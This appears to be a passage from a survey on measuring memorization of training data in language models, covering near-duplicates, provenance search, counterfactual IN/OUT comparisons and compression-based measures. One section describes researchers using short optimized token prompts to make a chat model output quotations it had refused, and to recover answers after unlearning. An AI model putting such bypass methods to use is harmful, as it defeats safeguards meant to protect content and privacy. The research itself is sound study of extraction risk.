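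Near-duplicates are common in real training data, even in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. For passages with 1,000 exact copies there, Shilov and colleagues estimated about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. Most text is less repetitive than these passages, but a count of exact copies can greatly understate how often a model has processed nearly the same words.

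Dentan and colleagues suspect that near-duplicates explain how models reproduce passages that have few exact copies, but the evidence is mixed. Prashanth and colleagues also counted near matches, and among their candidates for recollection, passages with more near matches were no more likely to be memorized.

### Searching the training data

OLMoTrace, the tool that found the Space Needle sentence, uses an index of every position in OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, sorted by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the tool finds where the phrase would fall in that order, as you would find a word in a dictionary. The neighboring entries share the longest opening with the phrase, so one lookup finds the longest match. The tool repeats the lookup from each position in the model's response.

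It then selects the most unusual matches. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and ranks the results from lowest to highest, which favors long matches with rare words. It keeps a number of matches equal to 5% of the tokens in the response, or 23 for a 450-token response. Finally, it ranks the documents that contain these matches by how relevant their words are to the conversation.

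The tool keeps a fixed share, so highlighted text in a response is not in itself a sign of copying. The score can also mislead because it treats each token separately. For example, "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" consists of rare words, but the phrase is common because designers use it as filler text on many web pages.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues demonstrate OLMoTrace on a Tolkien-style story in which OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure". The tool found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase is ordinary English and also a well-known line from a film of *The Hobbit*, so OLMo might have produced it without that document. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the tool found a line of arithmetic from the solution in the training data, though OLMo could also have calculated it.

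A search that finds no match is also limited evidence against copying. In tests reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers took pieces of code and renamed the identifiers, which are the names programmers choose for things such as variables. Each new name interrupted the match with the source and left short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token extracts, but on extracts longer than 15 tokens it was 30 to 45 points behind on a 100-point score for ranking the true source near the top. Longer extracts usually make a source easier to identify, but these contained more renamed identifiers.

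### Human writing as a baseline

People also produce phrases that already exist on the web. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked how often models do this in ordinary use, and whether people do it as often. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda. The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text. They measured the share of each response that fell within an exact match of at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words, excluding text taken from the prompt. The average share was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model.

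That figure combines copying with common phrases. One match was part of a sentence about the frequency of microwaves, which appears on only a handful of web pages. Another was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. To estimate how much human writing would match, the researchers collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended, and had the models write on the same subjects. For all three kinds of writing, the median human text contained no 50-character match. The medians for the models were as high as 7.5%. Without the human texts, it would be hard to know whether such an overlap is unusual or whether most people writing on the same subject would use the same words.

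The film reviews were an exception, because the human average was above 7% although the median was zero. The researchers checked 135 human reviews that matched web text for at least 80% of their length and found that 122 were copies of reviews already online. Plagiarism by a few people had raised the average, making the gap between models and people look smaller than it is.

But people are an imperfect substitute for a model that never trained on a text. They have also read widely, and slang and spelling mistakes may make their writing match edited web pages less often. A model that writes conventional prose could match more often without having stored any particular passage.

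Comparing model outputs about earlier and later events partly addresses this problem. When Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of the training data as for later ones. They attribute the difference largely to memorization. However, the web text they used to measure overlap ends in March 2022, before the later events, so wording specific to those events could hardly match anything in it, whether or not the model had stored that wording. The remaining overlap for later events may consist of stock phrases or text copied from older articles.

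### Length, distinctiveness and number of copies

Almost all of the models' responses contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. One of the longest matches was 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, which Claude 3 Opus reproduced. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to 6%, but the models still occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters. An instruction can more easily change which common phrases a model uses than prevent every long copy.

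How strongly a match supports copying depends on a ratio:

weight of a match = P(output if the model stored the passage) / P(output if it did not)

Suppose a model that hasn't stored a passage gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.5. It would produce ten tokens exactly about once in 1,000 attempts, and 50 tokens about once in a quadrillion. If the passage is a template and each token has a probability of 0.95, the model would produce all 50 about 8% of the time. The weight of that match, meaning how many times more likely it is from a model that has stored the passage, can't exceed about 13. Length therefore adds much less weight when the wording is predictable. A short match can carry a lot of weight if it is hard to guess, like a random phone number.

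A model is more likely to store a text if the training data contains more copies of it, including near-duplicates, but the output is then harder to trace to any one document. A software license is too long and specific for a model to guess, so a model that reproduces one word for word has almost certainly stored it, but any of a thousand copies may have contributed.

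## What changes when a text is left out of training?

A match between a model's output and a training text is stronger evidence of copying if a model that had never trained on the text would be unlikely to produce the same output. The most direct way to find out is to train such a model, which is how researchers measure counterfactual memorization.

### IN models and OUT models

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition for classifiers, which are models that assign a label such as "bird" to an image. A classifier memorizes an image's label to the extent that training on the image makes that label more likely:

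memorization = P(training label, image included) − P(training label, image left out)

An ordinary photograph of a sparrow scores close to zero, because the model can learn to label it from other sparrows. A sparrow photograph that someone has mislabeled "truck" can score close to one, because nothing else in the data would lead the model to that label.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the definition to language models. They measured a model's accuracy on a text, meaning the share of its tokens that the model ranks first when given the real text up to that point. Models trained with the text are its IN models, and models trained without it are its OUT models:

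memorization of a text = mean accuracy of its IN models − mean accuracy of its OUT models

If the IN models average 0.90 on a news report and the OUT models average 0.35, the report's score is the difference, 0.55. If the averages for a template page are 0.95 and 0.92, the IN models predict it better than they predict the report, but its score is only 0.03 because the OUT models have learned the template from other pages.

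Lesci, Meister and colleagues point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) that an extraction test can be seen as the same subtraction with the OUT result assumed to be zero. That assumption can fail for short or predictable text, which a model may produce without having trained on it.

Comparing one IN model with one OUT model is unreliable. Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order, so two models can differ more by chance than because of a single text. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but training a new set for every text would take a very large amount of computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that the number of training runs needed per example grows with 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable standard deviation of the estimate. With σ = 0.1, each example needs on the order of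 100 runs, so a collection of 50,000 images would need millions of runs.

They solved this by training each model on a random subset of the data. Each model is then an IN model for the examples in its subset and an OUT model for all the others. The same few hundred or few thousand models provide a score for every example, however many there are.

The shortcut measures something slightly different from Feldman's definition, because it estimates the effect of adding a text to a random part of the data rather than to all the rest. The score is also an average over many training runs, so it describes how firmly models of a certain design tend to store a text. A particular released model may have stored that text more or less firmly than the average.

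### Which texts depend on being in the training data

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. They used about 2 million documents from each collection and gave every model a random 25% of them, so each document had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. The models had roughly 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times. Four hundred models were more than enough, since rankings based on 192 models correlated at 0.99 or higher with rankings based on all 400.

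These are some of the scores from the news collection:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| A notice in capital letters about job discrimination against Jews | 0.65 |
| A page in English and Arabic acknowledging traditional landowners | 0.58 |
| A recipe for pork and wonton soup | 0.58 |
| A report about a Texas student whose school withdrew a suspension | 0.28 |
| A standard notice of new stock options for one company | 0.04 |

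The highest-scoring texts mostly had an unusual form, such as lists, tables, capital letters or several languages. Reports of specific events usually came next, and templates were near the bottom. The collection contains similar notices that differ from the stock-option notice in little more than the company, the dates and the prices.

A text can also score low because even its IN models predict it badly, as happened with garbled pages and some foreign-language text. The highest scores therefore went to texts of intermediate difficulty, which models could predict well only after training on them.

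Repetition raises extraction rates but lowers the score. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. The score falls because a document's OUT models may still train on its near-duplicates. If a document has ten near-duplicates, the chance that a random 25% of the data contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so nearly all of its OUT models have trained on at least one. A software license with a thousand copies would score close to zero even if every model could recite it.

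The size of the scores also depends on the 60 passes through the data. The models began to overfit after about five passes, getting worse at predicting new text while still improving on their training text. Scores kept growing with further passes, but 85% of the news documents never scored above 0.2. Developers of large models usually make only about one pass through most of their data.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, for a single pass over random halves of large sets of web pages. They tried to tell from a model's predictions whether a given page had been in its half, by comparing the model with others trained with and without that page. They measured success as the probability that a random training page looked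 more like training data than a random unseen page did. Chance is 0.5, and the result stayed below 0.7 at every model size.

Repetition raised the figure for a model with 44 million parameters from 0.62 after one pass through the full training set to 0.74 after two passes through half of it, with the same total amount of training. So a single exposure often leaves a trace too faint to distinguish reliably from chance. How easily a text could be detected did not correlate with how easily it could be extracted, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

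### Influence on other texts

The same models can show how training on one text affects predictions of another. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence:

influence of x on y = mean accuracy on y of models trained with x − mean accuracy on y of models trained without x

Memorization is the influence of a training text on the model's performance on that same text. The researchers also calculated how much each training document influenced performance on news articles they had kept out of training. For most of these articles, no single training document made a noticeable difference.

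The strongest influence, 0.38, came from a training document that was the same article under a slightly different web address. Influence was 0.12 between two websites' versions of a news agency report about the retired Pope Benedict, and 0.07 between two somewhat differently worded accounts of the same ice hockey game. The researchers could see no relation between texts when the influence was below 0.02. So in these small models, influence mostly depended on shared wording. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models might show strong influence between texts that share only their meaning.

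A training document generally needed a high memorization score to have much influence, but documents scoring above 0.4 tended to have less influence. Many of these were badly formatted pages from which the models could learn nothing useful about other texts.

The researchers also applied the measure to articles generated by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the whole news collection. One generated article listed exchange rates for the Azerbaijani currency on April 15. A training report with the rates for March 15 had an influence of 0.18 on it. The measure might therefore help trace outputs that copy a format and fill in new figures. However, the researchers calculated the influence using their own small models. The result shows that training on the March report makes the April article easier for those models to predict, but Grover may have learned the format from other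 reports in the series.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorized

Feldman argued that a model sometimes needs to memorize to achieve the best possible accuracy on new cases, so memorization may not always be a fault that better training would remove.

The argument starts from a long-tailed distribution, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for example, vary in species, angle and surroundings, and some combinations will appear only once among n training images. If the model can't work out the label of such an image from the other images, it has to memorize the label.

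Whether memorizing the example helps depends on how rare the combination is. A combination that accounts for about 1 in n photographs will probably come up again when people use the model, so memorizing the example helps. A freak image may never be followed by a similar one. The model can't tell from a single example which of the two it has. If it ignores all such examples, it will miss the useful ones, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both kinds. The same reasoning applies to some mislabeled examples, provided the given label is still the most likely one.

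Feldman proved that every one-off example a model fails to fit adds at least a certain amount to its expected error, and calculated that amount for a typical long-tailed case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one left unfitted adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error. With ten equally common labels, a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

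The proof assumes that the model cannot predict a rare kind well without an example, and that fitting one example helps with others of its kind. If few kinds have a frequency near 1 in n, not memorizing barely reduces accuracy. The result also concerns labels. Remembering that an odd-looking animal is a bird takes much less information than storing the photograph, so the proof does not by itself explain why a language model would need to recite a novel.

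Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by training 2,000 models, each on 70% of the images. About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images from training reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorized images therefore improved accuracy somewhat more than randomly chosen ones did, even though some were outliers or had wrong labels.

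The theory also predicts that single memorized examples help with particular new cases. The researchers found 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the total, for which exactly one memorized training image made a large difference. In most of the pairs they inspected, the two photographs looked alike.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained models on strings from artificial languages with known grammars and used a stricter test than Zhang and colleagues. A string counted as memorized only once the model predicted it better than a model trained without it ever did. Even by this test, models memorized some strings before they reached their best performance on new ones.

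The models memorized common strings first, according to a test based on a fixed level of accuracy. The stricter test often reversed this order, because a common string shares more of its structure with other strings, and a model can learn to predict it well from those other strings alone.

### Estimates from one or two training runs

Training hundreds of models is out of the question for the largest ones. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate counterfactual memorization from checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers save at intervals during training. Their method, called difference-in-differences, comes from economics. It compares how predictions change for texts the model trains on with how they change over the same period for texts it never trains on:

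effect = (later − before) for the trained texts − (later − before) for the untrained texts

Suppose the average log-probability of a group of texts is −6,000 just before the model trains on them and −5,900 at a later checkpoint, an improvement of 100. Over the same period, the average for texts the model has not trained on improves from −6,050 to −5,980, or by 70. The model has become better at predicting text in general, which accounts for 70 of the 100. The remaining 30 is the estimated effect of training on the group.

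The comparison assumes that, if the model had trained on neither group of texts, its predictions would have improved by the same amount on both, on average. The two groups don't have to be equally easy to predict. Nobody can observe whether the assumption holds, but it is plausible when the training order is random, as it was for the Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues studied. They used a deduplicated version of the training data and considered checkpoints from the first pass through it.

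All eight Pythia models showed an effect immediately after training on a group of texts. The effect was larger early in training, when each update changes the parameters more, but later updates also erased more of these early effects. By the end of the pass, the effect was undetectable for many groups, and the models had retained the most recent texts best. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that researchers could use a model with 410 million parameters to predict the pattern for one with 12 billion.

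These estimates describe a particular trained model, unlike the average over many random subsets. But they give only an average for all the texts the model processed between two checkpoints, so they cannot show whether it memorized any one of them. Researchers also cannot make these estimates for models whose developers release neither checkpoints nor training data.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. It splits a collection of texts at random and trains one model on each half, so each serves as the OUT model for the other's texts. It then takes the difference between the log-probabilities the two models give each token. With only one pair of models, chance differences between training runs remain, so the result is more reliable as an average over many texts than for any single text.

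They used this method and several other scores to study when models store an answer and when they work it out. They fine-tuned Pythia models to produce each applicant's "portal number" from an invented job application. A hidden rule determined the number from six details in the file. With an easy rule, the models learned to calculate the numbers and had memorized almost nothing when they performed best on new applications. With harder rules, they failed to find the pattern and began to associate each number with the applicant's name and ID instead. When the researchers removed the file and supplied only the name and ID, the memorization scores were higher for every rule the models had failed to learn. The form of the task stayed the same, so whether the models stored the answers depended on whether they could find the rule.

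### Models released with and without inserted texts

Researchers can also choose the texts in advance and train matching models with and without them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model was trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, short biographies, chats and test questions added. The additions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

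The researchers randomly assigned each text to be added to the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. On the web, simple texts may be the ones people repeat most, so it is hard to tell whether a model predicts a text well because the text is simple or because it is common. Random assignment makes the number of added copies independent of a text's simplicity. They also removed web documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The texts assigned zero copies provide a baseline within the same model, and the model trained without any insertions provides another.

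For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. The final 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorization of the texts when the researchers inserted them only during the first quarter of training. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained on them throughout. These results come from a controlled experiment and agree with the forgetting that Lesci and colleagues inferred from checkpoints.

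As with canaries, memorization was detectable in the model's probabilities with fewer copies than in its output. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probabilities to recent Wikipedia passages after four copies, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16.

The test questions separate memorization from generalization especially clearly. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a single copy of the questions raised accuracy on them in three sets. Accuracy on questions from the same sets that the researchers had not inserted mostly stayed the same, but it fell in WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande questions in one format and tested them in another, the models did worse on them than on questions they had never trained on, so they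 had learned particular strings without getting better at the task.

Training such pairs of models takes a lot of compute, so *Train Once, Answer All* combines ten experiments in one training run. The experiments' insertions and other changes affect 1.8% of the training data, and the comparison model is an existing OLMo model of the same design, trained without them. Repeating a set of test questions four times in the training data raised accuracy on them by about 1 percentage point more than on comparable questions, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19 points more. Experiments that share a run could distort one another's results, but checks on partly trained models found very little interaction between them.

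### Estimates without retraining

None of these methods works when all a researcher has is one finished model and a sample of its training data. Tiwari and colleagues' prior-aware memorization, which produced the earlier estimate of how many apparent copies are common text, is designed for that situation. It replaces the missing OUT model with a comparison inside the model itself. For a prefix p and suffix s, a passage has to meet two conditions:

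P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its own prefix. In the second, P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 prefixes for each estimate.

Suppose a model gives a stock phrase and a phone number each a probability of 0.3 after their own prefixes. Someone trying to extract them would succeed equally often with either. If the phrase has an average probability of 0.1 after other prefixes, its ratio is 3. If the phone number has an average of one in a million, its ratio is 300,000, which indicates that the model has tied the phone number to one particular prefix.

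To compare this ratio with counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and selected 50 passages ending in a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which appeared about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which appeared once. For each passage, they trained another model without that combination of prefix and suffix, leaving other uses of the name in place. The ratio and the counterfactual score had a correlation of 0.71 on a logarithmic scale, so one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The sample is also small, and the researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

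The earlier estimate of 55% to 90% comes from Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. The share of extractable passages that failed the criterion was highest when the suffix was a four-token name, often that of a famous person or place. Even in a set of 50-token suffixes from passages known to occur only once in the training data, around 40% failed. Larger models had more passages that met the criterion, but these generally made up a smaller share of the extractable passages.

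These percentages depend on the cutoff n. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model, using the average ratio for suffixes that are easy to predict. This does not guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms. Ratios also vary with the model's size and the diversity of its data. The method needs prefixes that resemble the training data, so they tested only base models and warned that chat training could bias the estimate.

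The ratio can be low for text the model has stored, as with the slogan mentioned earlier, and high when the model has only followed a pattern. For example, a model that counts correctly gives the next numbers in a sequence a high probability after the earlier numbers and a low probability elsewhere. Tiwari and colleagues recommend using the ratio to rank passages, not as a calibrated substitute for the counterfactual score.

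## What do with-and-without comparisons miss about what a model learned?

If IN models predict a text much better than OUT models do, training on the text made a difference, but the gap doesn't show whether the models stored the text or learned something from it that they can also apply elsewhere. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model can store a text completely even when leaving out that one document would change almost nothing.

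### Texts with several copies

Suppose each model trains on a random 25% of the data. Its accuracy on a news report is 0.90 if it trained on at least one copy and 0.35 if it trained on none. With a single copy in the data, the score is 0.55. With k copies, an OUT model for one of them still reaches 0.90 unless its data also lacks the other k − 1 copies, which happens with probability 0.75^(k−1). The score for each copy is therefore:

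score = 0.55 × 0.75^(k−1)

| Copies in the data | Score for each copy | Models that trained on at least one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 94% |

With ten copies, almost every model has learned the report, yet the score is close to zero.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested the effect of near-duplicates on GPT-Neo 1.3B. They used 1,000 unique question-answer pairs and 100 questions that each had five versions of the answer (the original and four with one token changed). They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and calculated the score from the models' loss, a measure of prediction error. The score averaged 1.41 for the unique pairs and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. But the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers more closely, with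 an average textual similarity of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique answers.

The calculation above would predict a larger drop, to a sixteenth of the score instead of about a third, because only one OUT model in 16 would lack all four other versions. A model probably could not learn the answer fully from one version. Each altered version also contained a random token that a model could learn only from that version.

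Meeus and colleagues recommend measuring how much every training text influences the prediction of a given text, not just the text's influence on itself. The strongest influence was on average about nine times the second strongest for unique pairs, but only 1.3 times for pairs with near-duplicates. A ratio close to 1 is therefore a warning that the score may understate what the models stored. The same check worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One photograph had an influence of 0.6680 on its own prediction, and another that looked almost identical had an influence of 0.6681 on that same prediction.

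This check becomes less useful as the number of copies grows. In the calculation above, each of fifty copies would have an influence of less than 0.000001, far too small to distinguish from noise.

### Removing every copy

A more direct solution is to remove all the copies together. The gap in the example is then 0.55, however many copies there were. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with email addresses that a model began to reproduce only after training on a further batch of text. The batch contained overlapping text, such as the same names. When the researchers removed all the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, the model memorized only 10 of 177 such addresses.

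Researchers then have to decide what counts as a copy, because altered copies also strengthen a model's memory of a text. Developers often remove repeated passages by searching for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token sequence was enough to avoid such a filter.

Such near-duplicates are common in the Pile, the public collection that the Pythia models trained on. Almost 30% of its repeated sequences also appeared in at least one version that differed by four tokens or fewer. An OUT model may therefore have trained on nearly the same words even after researchers removed every exact copy.

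A broader rule, such as Liu and colleagues' strictest filter, can remove so much text that the model learns less in general. Researchers could also remove a whole source, such as a website or everything by one author. This would remove copies within that source but not quotations elsewhere. The gap between models trained with and without the source would also include whatever the model learned from it about its subject and style, so the gap would show that the model depends on the source, but not that it stored any particular passage.

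### Dependence without copying

Even with a single unique document, a high score shows only that the model's predictions depend on it. Suppose only one page in the training data mentions a certain bridge. The page begins with the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1981 and gives its opening year, 1931, further down. An IN model may predict "1981" because it stored the opening sentence, or because it learned when the bridge opened and added fifty. An OUT model can do neither, so the score is the same in both cases. A question about the hundredth anniversary, which the page doesn't mention, would help tell these cases apart.

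Ghosh and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial language, with and without one particular string. Including the string improved predictions of that string and of new strings with a similar grammatical structure. The benefit shrank as the structures became less alike, and sometimes including the string made predictions slightly worse. A string's own score may therefore reflect both storage of that string and learning about the grammar.

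Measuring how training on a page affects predictions of other texts can help to separate generalization from copying. If training on a page improves predictions of a paraphrase with little wording in common, the model has learned more than the page's exact words. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this with two versions of the same Wikipedia article written far apart in time, though the test may need larger models than theirs.

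### Hard texts and the choice of measure

A low score can also occur when both groups of models fail, as they did on the garbled pages in Zhang and colleagues' data. Part of the difficulty is that their performance measure counts a token as correct only if the model ranks it first. Suppose training raises the probability of a rare token from 1 in 50,000 to 0.2, but another token remains more likely. Accuracy does not change, although the model now needs about 13 fewer bits to encode the token. If the probability instead rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and the correct token moves into first place, accuracy on that token goes from 0 to 1, but the model needs only about 0.06 fewer bits to encode it.

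Comparing log-probabilities would detect the first change and give little weight to the second. The differences have no upper limit, however, so a few very unlikely tokens can dominate the result for a whole document. The same number can also mean different things in different papers, because Meeus and colleagues subtract losses, while Ghosh and colleagues divide the difference by the OUT model's loss to get a score between 0 and 1.

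Averaging over a long document can hide a short memorized passage. If a model memorizes only a ten-token phone number from a 1,000-token page, its accuracy on the page rises by at most 0.01. Scoring each token separately, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do, avoids this, but single-token scores are noisier.

### Many models or one model

The score is an average over many training runs, so it does not show what any one model has stored. Suppose a text's IN models average 0.70 accuracy and its OUT models average 0.35. The score is 0.35 whether every IN model is at 0.70 or half reproduce the text perfectly and the other half reach only 0.40.

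The average is useful to a developer deciding whether to include a document in future training, but a court that wants to know whether a particular product contains a novel needs evidence about that product. One could compare the product with a group of OUT models. If the OUT models' accuracy on a passage ranged from 0.30 to 0.40 and the product's was 0.95, chance differences between runs would be unlikely to explain the gap. But the OUT models would have to resemble the product in size, design and the rest of their training data.

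With-and-without comparisons take too much computation for the largest models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on a quarter of the data each, which takes about as much computation as 100 full training runs. They could do this because their models and training sets were small.

Those models also made 60 passes through their data, so the results show which texts small models store after heavy repetition. A large model might not store the same texts after a single exposure. The Hubble models and Lesci and colleagues' checkpoint method provide evidence from larger models and fewer passes, but mostly about groups of texts.

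### Contextual memorization

With repeated training, an OUT model can overfit to its own training texts and get worse at predicting the text left out. Some of the final gap between IN and OUT models may therefore come from the OUT models' decline.

Ghosh and colleagues' stricter test, described earlier, avoids this because the IN model has to beat the best result the OUT model ever reached. They express the margin as a score, called contextual memorization:

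contextual memorization = (lowest OUT loss − current IN loss) / lowest OUT loss

Suppose the OUT model's loss on a string falls to a low of 1.0 after five passes and rises to 1.6 after twenty, when the IN model's loss is 0.8. Comparing the two models after twenty passes gives (1.6 − 0.8) / 1.6, or 0.5. Contextual memorization uses the OUT model's lowest loss instead, which gives (1.0 − 0.8) / 1.0, or 0.2. The contextual score can never be the higher of the two, because the OUT model's lowest loss can't be greater than its loss at any particular time.

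The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a simple rule that counts a string as memorized once its loss falls below 0.2. When the models were best at predicting new strings, they had memorized none of the strings in a highly varied language by this rule, but nearly all of them by the contextual measure. In a more repetitive language, they had memorized nearly every string by the simple rule, but only some by the contextual measure. Adding training data increased memorization by the simple rule but reduced it by the contextual measure, because models trained without a string predicted it better when they had more data.

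Contextual memorization still requires an OUT model for each string. To save computation, Ghosh and colleagues instead used the loss on an unseen string that is equally common in the language. They acknowledge that two equally common strings may not be equally hard to learn. The measure also doesn't resolve the bridge example, because an IN model that learned only the opening year could predict "1981" better than an OUT model ever would.

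For released models, Ghosh and colleagues used a different model as the baseline. They took 10,000 strings that Pythia 1B reproduces from its training data and tested OLMo 1B, which was trained on a separate collection, on them. OLMo did at least as well as Pythia on 38.52% of the strings. The researchers concluded that these strings are predictable from context, but that conclusion is too strong. One of their examples is a long code that web pages use to check that a file has not changed. OLMo completed it perfectly. Nobody can guess such a code from context, so both models must have stored it, presumably because it is on many web pages and was in both collections.

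### Compression by short prompts

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, argue that retraining many large models is impractical for legal use. Their alternative needs only the finished model. They look for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a given text exactly under greedy decoding, and calculate:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

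If six tokens are enough to produce a 30-token quotation, the ratio of the quotation's length to the prompt's is 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorized if this ratio is above 1. They reason that when a prompt is much shorter than the text, most of the information has to come from the model.

The prompt can be any string of tokens and is usually gibberish. The search starts with five random tokens and repeatedly changes them to make the text more likely. It then tries again with one token fewer if it succeeded, or five more if it failed.

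In tests on Pythia models, the search never found a prompt shorter than the text when the text was a random string or a sentence from a news article published after the models were trained. For Pythia 1.4B, it found a shorter prompt for almost half of a set of famous quotations. Because these quotations have many copies, a comparison that left out one copy at a time would give most of them a score near zero.

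The method can also find text that a model normally withholds. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a chat-trained Llama model not to give famous quotations. It refused an ordinary request for one, but produced the quotation when they added a couple of specially chosen tokens to the request. They also trained a model on invented author profiles, then trained it further to forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could not answer any question about those profiles word for word, but short prompts still produced many of the answers.

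A high ratio of output length to prompt length does not always mean that the model has stored the output. The instruction to count from 1 to 1,000 is much shorter than the output, and a model that has learned to count can follow it. Schwarzschild and colleagues call such cases a gray area and leave them aside because they focus mainly on creative works.

The prompt can also carry a lot of information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, six tokens can encode about 94 bits. A predictable 30-token sentence might need only 90 bits, so in principle a prompt could specify it even if the model had never stored it. The search found no such prompts for the later news articles, which is some reassurance, but they could still exist for more predictable text. A low ratio is also inconclusive, because the search can miss the shortest prompt and the true ratio may be higher.

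### Counting bits

Morris and colleagues also wanted a measure that depends only on the final model and the text. The number of bits needed to encode a text is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability a model gives it, so they calculate unintended memorization as follows:

unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

Suppose a passage takes 640 bits to encode without a model, 100 with the reference model and 60 with the trained model. The trained model saves 580 bits. The 40 bits it saves beyond the reference model are unintended memorization, and the other 540 count as generalization.

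Morris and colleagues based their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so every string contains exactly 704 bits. As they trained a model on more strings, the total number of bits it stored rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not go into storage.

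The estimate comes from models with fewer than 20 million parameters. It is a lower bound, because training may not find the parameters that store the most. It also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to other small models trained on randomly assigned labels and obtained about 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 6 billion bits instead of 29 billion.

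For ordinary text, the result depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the trained model's own data, so a reference model may have stored the passage being tested. If both models can recite a software license, its unintended memorization is close to zero, and the bits they save on it count as generalization. With a weaker reference model, ordinary knowledge of the language that the reference lacks counts as memorization. Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorization as a version of their measure in which the reference is another model of the same family, so choosing the OUT models is also a choice of reference.

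They also compared extraction from training texts with extraction from unseen ones, after carefully removing duplicates. As the training set grew, the two rates became almost equal, so in the largest sets generalization could account for nearly all the successful extractions. This result is an average for small models and text without repetition, so it is compatible with Llama 3.1 70B having stored nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

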